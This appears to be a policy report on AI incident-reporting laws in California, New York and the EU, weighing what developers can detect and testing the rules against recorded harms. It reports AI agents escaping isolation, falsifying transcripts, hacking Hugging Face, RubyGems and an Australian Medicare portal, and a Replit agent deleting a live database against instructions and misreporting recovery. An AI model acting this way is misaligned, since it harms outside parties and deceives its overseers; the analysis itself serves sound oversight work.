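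The AI Act's model rules apply mainly to models on the EU market, so the internal model might not have triggered a reporting duty by itself. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the act, and that a useful report would then have to describe every model that played a significant part. This reading seems sensible, but it relies on the coincidence that one of the models was released publicly that month.

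Neither the guidelines nor the Code defines "serious". LawAI points to the number of agents, their escape from isolation and their falsified transcripts as signs of seriousness. These have more to do with how dangerous the models might be than with how much Hugging Face lost. On that approach, a breach with trivial losses could still be serious, whereas the American definitions mostly apply only after an injury has occurred.

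Even mandatory reports may have little effect. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the EU doesn't require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. OpenAI did allow outside researchers to investigate the breach, but at its request they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded.

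### The RubyGems incident

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry from which programmers download packages for the Ruby language. They uploaded hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal, which also came to light later.

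LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty may partly explain OpenAI's silence. If the credential theft failed, a developer might regard it as a near miss, and it isn't clear whether the EU's rules cover near misses. A developer might also say that filling a registry with unwanted packages is a nuisance and not a serious breach, although anyone who installed a malicious package could have exposed their employer's systems as well as their own. OpenAI's reasons aren't public, so its silence doesn't prove that it read the law narrowly.

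Under the same definition, the developer reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face but did not report another attack by its agents on an outside service. The Hugging Face notification is therefore not proof that the European duty works reliably.

### Why lawmakers set the bar so high

SB 53 was a political compromise after the veto of SB 1047, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as requiring transparency rather than imposing regulatory control. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes the reporting mechanism as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". An earlier draft set an even higher threshold, 100 deaths, according to the Assembly's analysis of that version.

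There are better reasons for a high reporting threshold than compromise alone. An emergency office that receives thousands of minor complaints may overlook a serious incident. Developers may also be more candid if they have few reports to make and expect officials to take each one seriously. A count of injuries is easier to check than a judgment about how worrying a model's behaviour was.

How strong the argument about volume is depends on which events the law would add. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had suffered something reportable each week, that product alone would have generated 26,000 reports a year. Escapes from testing are far rarer. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped and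 exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An office could read dozens of reports in full, so the fear of being overwhelmed is a poor reason to exclude events like the Hugging Face breach. It is a better reason not to send every deployment harm to the Office of Emergency Services, although another agency or a system of sampling might cope with them.

Few people defend the threshold as it stood in 2025. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53 since the summer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that when the act passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. That is awkward for a law meant to inform the state about incidents.

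### The Institute for Law and AI's amendments

LawAI proposes requiring developers to report certain events once they occur, even if no one is injured. Its list, which would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, includes unauthorized access to unreleased weights, models evading their developer's controls, cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and damage to critical infrastructure. An observer can usually tell whether these events have happened, so the developer would not have to estimate catastrophic risk first.

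The proposal also removes the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for certain harms. Developers would have to report a single death, a serious injury or substantial property damage if a model materially contributed to it within one of the existing catastrophic-risk categories or through automated AI research. This would cover some deployment harms, such as a theft that an agent carried out on its own in a customer's product. Most of the bank's problems would still not be covered. The agent that paid people twice malfunctioned but didn't steal anything, and LawAI's list doesn't include encouraging a customer to borrow too much.

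Another amendment would require frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. LawAI's reason is that smaller models will probably surpass today's frontier models as training becomes more efficient. The change would also cover more of the models businesses use, because they often choose a developer's smaller and cheaper ones. It wouldn't cover the bank's model if that model came from a company that had never trained a frontier model.

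Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. The public health category could be important for chatbots. OpenAI recognised that its sycophantic GPT-4o update raised mental-health concerns, which it might have had to report under this rule. But because the duty would depend on the developer's opinion, a company could avoid reporting by not forming one. LawAI tries to limit such deliberate ignorance by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. How much those procedures could detect in other companies' products is a separate question.

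The other amendments concern what the state does with a report:

- The emergency office could add new reportable categories by regulation, without a new statute.
- It could compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with outside experts. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years.
- Quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, would replace the present summaries of whatever internal assessments developers choose to make.
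- The office could share reports with other states and send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability.

The alerts would go to developers, but a bank that uses the vulnerable model might need to act just as quickly. This omission is fairly small and easy to fix, but it shows how closely the proposal follows SB 53 in treating the companies that train models as the important parties.

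GovAI makes several similar recommendations, including reports on near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents. It also asks for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. These would be useful well beyond testing, since the victim of an attack by an unknown agent has no obvious way to tell which developer's model the agent used. GovAI and LawAI both favour some protection for developers that report early, similar to what aviation regulators give people who report safety problems.

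In Europe, LawAI wants the AI Office to clarify that serious breaches include attacks by models, and that a near miss counts when it shows a material increase in systemic risk. LawAI would also extend the reporting duty to the Code's other systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Of its suggestions, this one might do the most to capture deployment harms, since manipulation usually happens in conversation with users. The AI Office might be able to make the change through its guidelines, though a court could read the act more narrowly.

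### California's order and the November recommendations

Newsom responded to the summer's incidents on 18 September 2026 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. The agency had to consider auditors stationed inside large developers' laboratories, independent verification of safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. It also had to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as those developers had recently reported.

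The order's preamble mentions safeguards around the deployment of AI models, but these four items concern frontier developers and their models. The item on incidents starts from escapes and hacking, and doesn't call for recommendations on everyday harms to users or on reports from companies that deploy models. The order also speeds up two new laws on independent auditors, who will be able to assess AI systems as well as models. That could eventually bring some products under closer inspection, but auditing a product is different from reporting the harm it has caused.

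California published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, and they would go considerably further than SB 53. The Governor announced that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident and would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

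These plans would partly cover deployment, because auditors would continue to assess a model after its release. A shutdown order could also stop a developer from serving a dangerous model to thousands of products at once, though it could do little about copies that people had already downloaded. But CalMatters reports that the recommendations focus only on catastrophic risk and don't explore protection from automated discrimination, job loss, or threats to children's safety or mental health. Neither the governor's announcement nor the press accounts mention a duty on deployers to report anything, so the bank could still keep its complaints to itself under the new plan.

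The recommendations' coauthors argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. This may be true of harms that appear in a model's answers, such as flattery. The auditors' training would probably help much less with harms that depend on the bank's set-up, which an auditor at the developer's offices would never see.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers.

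A wider definition would still leave out incidents for which no frontier developer is responsible. Responding to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the company that trained the model might fall below every threshold in the state laws and might never learn that its model was involved.

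## Who learns of a harm, and what a developer can detect

A developer can report only the harms it learns about. When a product like the bank's agent hurts someone, several parties usually hold part of the evidence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see every potential sign of harm, since partner companies, cloud providers or the makers of downstream applications may hold the signs. The entries below describe the usual position, though contracts can change many of them.

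| Actor | Prompts and outputs | Setting | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often, depending on how it supplies the model | Only what the prompts reveal | Rarely | Can test the model, but not the finished product |
| Cloud host | Carries them, and may scan or store them | Knows the customer's account, seldom its purpose | No | Can check its own service for faults |
| Product company | Usually, if it keeps logs | Knows the instructions, tools and data | Sometimes, from support requests | Can test the product, but not how the developer trained the model |
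| Deployer | Depends on its contract with the product company | Yes | Often, from complaints and its own records | Seldom |
| User | Their own conversations | Their own circumstances | Often first | Seldom |
| Affected person | Usually none | In part | Yes, but may not know that AI played a role | No |
| Hospital or police | Only if they obtain a device or account records | In part | Yes, if the harm is severe | Can investigate a single case |
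| Outside researcher | Public or donated conversations, and their own tests | Only what a study collects | Sometimes, across many people | Can test explanations |

### Seeing the exchange but not the outcome

The bank customer, for example, keeps borrowing because the agent encourages him. The developer may hold the whole conversation, in which he asks whether another overdraft is sensible and the agent tells him it sounds manageable. But the developer doesn't know whether he took the overdraft, repaid it, or also owes money to two other banks. The bank can see the overdrafts mount up, but its account records don't contain the agent's advice, and its staff have little reason to read the chat until he complains.

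Health harms are also hard for a developer to detect. If a chatbot user mentions chest pain and then stops writing, the developer can't tell whether he is in hospital or asleep. If he is in hospital, the doctors know how ill he is but probably won't ask what a chatbot told him. Relatives sometimes make the connection. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over their teenage son's suicide, found his chatbot conversations on his phone.

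Finding the cause can require records from a third company. Suppose the updated model took longer to answer, and the product company's software resent any request that got no reply within ten seconds, so the bank's payments went out twice. The developer would see two valid requests with correct answers, and the bank would see two payments. The timeout would appear only in the product company's logs, which it might not check until the bank called.

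Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms unless the people affected report them. But those people may not know they were harmed. A customer who never hears about hardship relief, for example, won't know to complain that it wasn't offered. The evidence of unequal treatment may also be split, with the transcripts at the product company and the fee records at the bank.

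### How the channel changes the developer's view

A developer sees the most when people use its own app. OpenAI runs the model, the product and the accounts for ChatGPT, so it can follow one person's conversations over months, read the ratings they give and suspend their account. But it knows only what people type, and they can open a second account.

The developer receives the product company's standing instructions with each API request, so it can often tell that the product serves a bank. But thousands of the bank's customers may use the product through a single access key. Unless the product company passes on an identifier for each customer, the developer can't tell whether ten worrying conversations involved one person or ten. OpenAI's standard API terms in 2025 allowed it to keep content for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, so if a customer complained about a conversation four months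 later, OpenAI would normally have deleted it.

Some business customers negotiate zero retention, which generally means that the developer stores neither prompts nor answers after it has replied. Banks and hospitals have good reason to want this, because it leaves one fewer copy of confidential records for someone to steal. An automatic filter can still check each exchange as it happens. But if the developer later learns of a new kind of failure, it can't search those customers' earlier conversations to see how often it had happened.

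When the product company rents the model through another firm's cloud, the host usually replaces the developer as the company able to monitor the model's use. In 2025, Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its model-hosting service, that the companies whose models it hosts could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. The host may run its own abuse filters, but none of the four frontier laws requires it, as a host, to report what those filters detect.

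A developer that releases a model's weights openly can count downloads from the original page, but not the copies that people pass on. For anything else, it has to rely on published research, news stories, online forums and what users choose to send in.

A developer could therefore monitor its own app carefully and still miss a harm in a product that reaches just as many people through another company's cloud. If the fault is in the model's weights, problems in the app can give early warning for every other product built on the same model, but monitoring the app can't reveal a fault that the product company introduced, such as its ten-second timeout.

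### The monitoring tools

Developers that hold the exchanges first search them with software. Sidhu and colleagues describe a system in which fast filters and classifiers check inputs and outputs while the model is answering. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as threats of violence or self-harm. Slower classifiers that cost more to run then examine the flagged exchanges, and other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast checks miss.

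Developers need layers of screening because serious events are rare. Suppose an app has 500 million conversations a week, and 500 of them involve a serious harm that is developing. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 450 real cases and about 500,000 false alarms. If a reviewer can read 1,000 conversations a week, the developer would need 500 reviewers. Adding a slower classifier that discards 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases would leave about 5,400 conversations, which six people could read. Together, the two classifiers would miss 95 of the 500 real cases, and the developer would not know which conversations those were.

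People then review some of what remains. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can measure false alarms but not misses, so a developer also has to sample conversations that no classifier flagged. The developer can reasonably estimate from a sample how often a common problem occurs, but the sample is very unlikely to include a particular person in danger.

Anthropic built a tool for studying use without having staff read individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works in steps:

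1. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the topic and the language, under instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without personal details.
4. The tool drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
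5. The tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

The researchers ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own app. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has also used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam, which is hard to spot when each message looks harmless. Clio's fourth step is a weakness for incident reporting, because the minimum group size protects privacy by removing rare conversations, and a new kind of serious harm may first appear in one.

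User reports can fill some of these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A production incident in a cloud service differs from an injury to a user, so the percentage doesn't carry over to deployment harms, but it suggests that automatic monitoring misses a lot even where a company runs the whole service itself. According to Wei and Heim, a 2023 Chinese regulation already requires companies that offer generative AI services to give users a way to report problems. The bank's customers, though, would normally complain to the bank.

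Developers also publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. These reports give more detail on methods and victims than a regulator would get from California's four-item form. But developers choose what goes into them, and a count of disrupted networks can rise because misuse has grown or because the developer has got better at finding it. The reports also concern attackers, so they would leave out an agent that simply gives bad advice.

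### Counting people in distress

OpenAI published the best-known figures on possible harm to users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

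These numbers show that many people in serious distress talk to ChatGPT, but not how many of them it harmed or helped, because OpenAI counted what people wrote and not what happened to them afterwards. In a US federal survey for 2023, about 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the previous year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. The survey asked people about a whole year, while OpenAI counted chats in a week, so comparing the two percentages can't settle whether ChatGPT users are at greater or lower risk than other people.

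The count is also uncertain. If OpenAI's method wrongly included 0.05% of all users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million should not have been counted. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results substantially.

OpenAI also reported that, on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is useful evidence about the model's answers. To learn whether better answers prevented any deaths, researchers would need to know what happened to users, which OpenAI can't learn from its logs. Ideally, they would collect this information with users' consent and include a comparison group.

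### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes a company statement confirming the ban. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), OpenAI's abuse-monitoring systems had flagged conversations that described violent scenarios, and employees had discussed whether to tell the police.

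OpenAI decided not to refer the account to the police because it concluded that the account did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It told the police about the account only after the attack. Once the police had announced the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had evaded the ban with a second account, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. She had therefore kept using ChatGPT after the ban without OpenAI knowing it was her.

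Other people knew of different warning signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* reports that police knew of the shooter's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned. She had also made a Roblox game about shooting people in a mall. The police did not know about her chats, and OpenAI presumably did not know about the guns.

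Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's failure to report the user a missed opportunity. A lower threshold for reporting would have drawbacks, however. OpenAI said that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families, and the technology lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police. Many people also write about violence without planning any. Still, a company that takes a threat seriously enough to ban someone has options between silence and a police visit, such as asking an outside specialist to look at the case.

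What ChatGPT told her is less certain. In September 2026 *Mother Jones* published what it said were her conversations, and its reporter said the chatbot had taught her how to get round its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). The magazine did not disclose its sources (paNOW, 2026, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*), so the claim needs confirmation.

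The answer would matter under a law like the EU's. If the attack had happened in Europe, the dispute would have been over whether the model's responses led to the deaths, even indirectly. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, because a person carried out the shooting and eight deaths are far below the law's threshold.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took place inside OpenAI, where a developer should be best able to detect harm. Someone had asked an OpenAI agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 19 June 2026, Australian time. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached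 patient records.

The breach did not occur in customer use, though the request resembles one a customer might have typed. Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the breach occurred while it was evaluating an unreleased model. The breach is therefore evidence about how quickly a developer notices what its own agents do, and only indirectly about harm in deployment.

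OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI had begun reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the breach during that review. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency didn't notice the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

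The victim had not noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. This is a strong argument for reporting by developers, since the only useful record of the breach seems to have been in OpenAI's logs.

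OpenAI nevertheless took almost eight weeks to read that record, partly because there was so much of it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated GPUs (the chips that run AI models), which cost more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

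Kwon said OpenAI further delayed the email because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even with partial information. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. This let it alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. That is much faster than 83 days, because OpenAI looked sooner. OpenAI could not monitor a customer's agent in the same way if the agent ran on another company's servers.

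### What it means to "discover" an incident

The dates in the Medicare case show that a legal deadline can fall much earlier or later depending on which event starts it. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted text gives developers 15 days from "discovering" it. The table applies several rules to the breach, assuming OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August. This comparison is hypothetical because SB 53 would not have required a report when no one was injured, New York's act is not yet in force, and it is doubtful that the EU duty covers a model used only internally.

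| Rule | What starts the deadline | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as the Assembly analysis described it | The incident | 4 July |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 15 August |
| EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | 17 August |
| SB 53, as enacted | Discovery | 27 August |

The Assembly analysis's version would have required OpenAI to report the breach before the company knew about it, which is a good reason for the enacted wording. But SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when someone there actually recognises it as one.

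Other laws define discovery more clearly. Under the federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA, a hospital has discovered a data breach on the first day it knew of the breach, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. Any employee's knowledge counts as the hospital's, unless that employee committed the breach. SB 53 contains neither provision.

The point about employees could matter a good deal in a large company. In late May, before the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance. A court might well attribute the team's knowledge to the company, but it would be harder to say that the company had discovered an incident when nobody yet understood what the signs meant.

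A developer that doesn't look for evidence of harm can largely escape California's reporting duty. If it is a large developer, it risks a penalty for breaking its own framework, but smaller frontier developers have no such framework. New York's "reasonable belief" rule can start the reporting period earlier, but it doesn't require a company to look for evidence.

The EU's written rules are stricter. Article 55 requires a provider to "keep track of" serious incidents, and a provider that never looks for them is hardly doing so. The act doesn't say when a provider becomes "aware" of an incident. In its guidelines on personal data, the European Data Protection Board treats a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and the AI Office could use the same test. The Code requires less certainty about cause. Once a signatory knows that its model was involved,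 it must report the incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm.

None of these rules deals well with harms that a developer knows of only as statistics. About 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so OpenAI could be almost certain that some of its users die by suicide without knowing of a particular death. It would then have no date, victim or chain of events to put in a report, and no evidence that ChatGPT had contributed. Regular reports of rates, with an explanation of how they were measured, would suit this kind of knowledge better than incident reports.

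Any rule that starts with discovery also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that reads more of its logs will discover more incidents, and each discovery can start a deadline and create a document for someone to use against it in court. OpenAI drew criticism over Tumbler Ridge partly because its monitoring had flagged the account. A company that had never looked could truthfully have said that it knew nothing. California's reporting deadline gives developers no additional reason to monitor, though they have other reasons, such as finding faults and keeping customers, and many clearly do monitor.

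### What the Code of Practice asks developers to look for

The EU's voluntary Code has the most developed answer to this problem. Its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, state that information about a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident. Signatories therefore accept that they need to gather relevant information before an incident occurs.

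The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns this into two sets of commitments. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" post-market monitoring, the EU's term for post-release monitoring. Signatories must take into account eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected groups, joint studies with outside researchers, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of public forums and software repositories. Those searches would still work for open-weight models. A developer that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model in those products too.

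Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already met the Code's criteria. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This access lets outside researchers examine the model much more closely than they could as ordinary customers, but they still can't see the bank's records.

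Measure 9.1, on incidents, requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell downstream companies, users and others about direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. These requirements are sensible because a developer that can't see an injury in its logs may still read about it in a newspaper. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after it had learned her name from the police.

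Developers must keep their incident records for at least five years, and their report must note any required information they lack. Under the Code, near misses can also reach the AI Office indirectly. If a near miss is serious enough to require a revised model report, the developer must give the AI Office access to the revised report within five business days.

This might not achieve much at the bank in Dublin. The developer has a lot of choice over what monitoring is "appropriate", and the purpose of the monitoring is to assess systemic risk, so the developer could reasonably give little attention to overdrafts. It must tell others about reporting channels only "if available", and a line in the API documentation might satisfy that duty. The product company would probably see that line, but the bank's complaints staff probably wouldn't, and the Code can't require either company to send anything.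 The law firm Latham & Watkins also observes in *EU AI Act* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so a signatory that received a complaint from the bank could still be unsure whether to report it.

Developers would like more clarity too. Discussing another episode of unintended behaviour, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A standard would help with incidents that a developer has already found, but less with those recorded only in another company's complaints.

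### Do developers know the most?

Part of the case for regulating developers was that they know more about their models than anyone else does. This is largely true of how a model was built, what it can do in tests and what it does inside the developer's own company. No one else could have searched the logs that revealed the Medicare breach. A developer also holds more conversations from its own app than anyone else, and it can find patterns in them that no single user could see.

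The case for relying on developers' reports is much weaker for harms than for faults in the weights. A developer sees less of the evidence as use moves from its own app to an API, then to another firm's cloud and finally to downloaded weights. Even in its own app, it seldom learns how things turned out. For comparison, Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which reports from healthcare staff identified new incidents most often, but reports from patients, their families and hospital risk managers also helped. Developers may well be the best single source for faults in the weights, and a reporting system could reasonably start with them.

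In the case of the bank's agent, though, the developer can't supply the most important facts, even if it is willing. To find out whether customers who write poor English paid more, an investigator would need fee records from the bank, transcripts and instructions from the product company, and tests of the model from the developer.

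## Testing the developer duties on recorded harms

A developer's report captures a harm only if the law covers both the company and the model, the event fits the law's definition, the developer learns of the event, and the report reaches someone who can act. Four kinds of recorded harm meet these conditions to very different degrees. The test for each is whether the company that trained the underlying model would have had to report it. Most of the events predate the laws, so the test assumes that all four laws were in force and applied where the harm occurred.

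### A death with a disputed cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them. Their lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025).

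OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports.

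No court has decided between these accounts. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. Families were still pressing such claims in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

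Under the three state laws, the dispute over cause would hardly matter. One death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe, and the chatbot's replies probably wouldn't count as a loss of control. The laws also don't add separate deaths together, so even if all twelve cases involved a death and a court held OpenAI responsible for every one, no single incident would be large enough to count as a catastrophe.

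If a teenager in Dublin had died in the same circumstances, whether OpenAI had to report the death would depend heavily on its cause, because the EU's definition includes a single death to which a model led even indirectly. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, but it probably exceeded the EU's threshold. It is uncertain when OpenAI learned of the death, since it could store every conversation without knowing that the user had died. It certainly knew by the time it received the parents' lawsuit, which was filed on 26 August. If OpenAI first learned of the death from the lawsuit that day, the Code of Practice's ten-day deadline would have expired around 5 September.

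OpenAI might still have argued that it had no reasonable grounds to suspect its model. The duty is useful in such cases only if developers report deaths for which they deny responsibility, and a company facing a lawsuit has reason to hesitate. Relatives do much of the investigating that connects a death to a chatbot. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in Lebanon, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions.

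### A rejected job applicant

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software without success, and that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2024 and allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action in 2025. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

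This case fails immediately under all four laws because Workday is not known to have trained a frontier model, and some of the rejections date from before employers could have used one. A similar product built on a frontier model is a fairer test. There is some reason to worry about such products, since Bloomberg journalists reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 ranked equally qualified fictional applicants differently depending on their names.

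The state laws would exclude the new version too, because nobody dies and the harm doesn't resemble the catastrophes they list. The EU definition could include it as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, but the developer would struggle to detect the breach. Suppose the tool passes 30% of younger applicants to an interview and only 24% of equally qualified older ones. Out of 1,000 older applicants, 60 lose an interview, but nobody can identify them. The developer sees one CV at a time, the employer holds the decisions, and each applicant knows only that they were rejected.

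### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit, a company that sells tools for building software. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make changes without permission. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin described this in public posts. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate customers' live databases from their development databases.

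Replit built the agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. As a product company, it had no duty to report under the frontier laws. The model's developer would have had no duty in the American states either, because nobody was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion. The agent's false statement doesn't fit the deception category, because it misled a customer rather than the developer.

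The EU's wider definition probably wouldn't cover Lemkin's case, because LawAI reads "property" as physical objects and Lemkin recovered his data. But if an agent made the same mistake with a hospital's medication records and a patient died, the EU definition would cover it. The developer's model could behave identically in both cases, and only the hospital might know that the mistake had killed a patient.

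### Fraud with a downloaded model

Suppose criminals download an open-weight model, train away its refusals, and use it to break into a shop's network and defraud its customers. Many of the models they could choose fall below the American compute threshold. If they choose one above it, the fraud falls outside the definition because people direct it and the losses are well below $1 billion.

In Europe, on LawAI's reading, the intrusion might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the developer would have no logs of the attack, and would probably learn that its model was involved only if an investigator found a copy, recognised it under whatever name the criminals had given it, and told the developer.

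Deepfake tools, which make convincing fake images, video or speech, show how hard it is to deal with software once it has spread. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 296 deepfake incidents reported between March 2017 and September 2025. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, they estimated that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. They note that users had copied the tools thousands of times and that no company or regulator could recall them.

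The study measured availability by the number of stars that programmers had given eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the size of the estimated rise is not very reliable. The point about recalls doesn't depend on that estimate. Many face-swapping tools also aren't general-purpose models, so a frontier law wouldn't cover them even if its definition of an incident included fraud.

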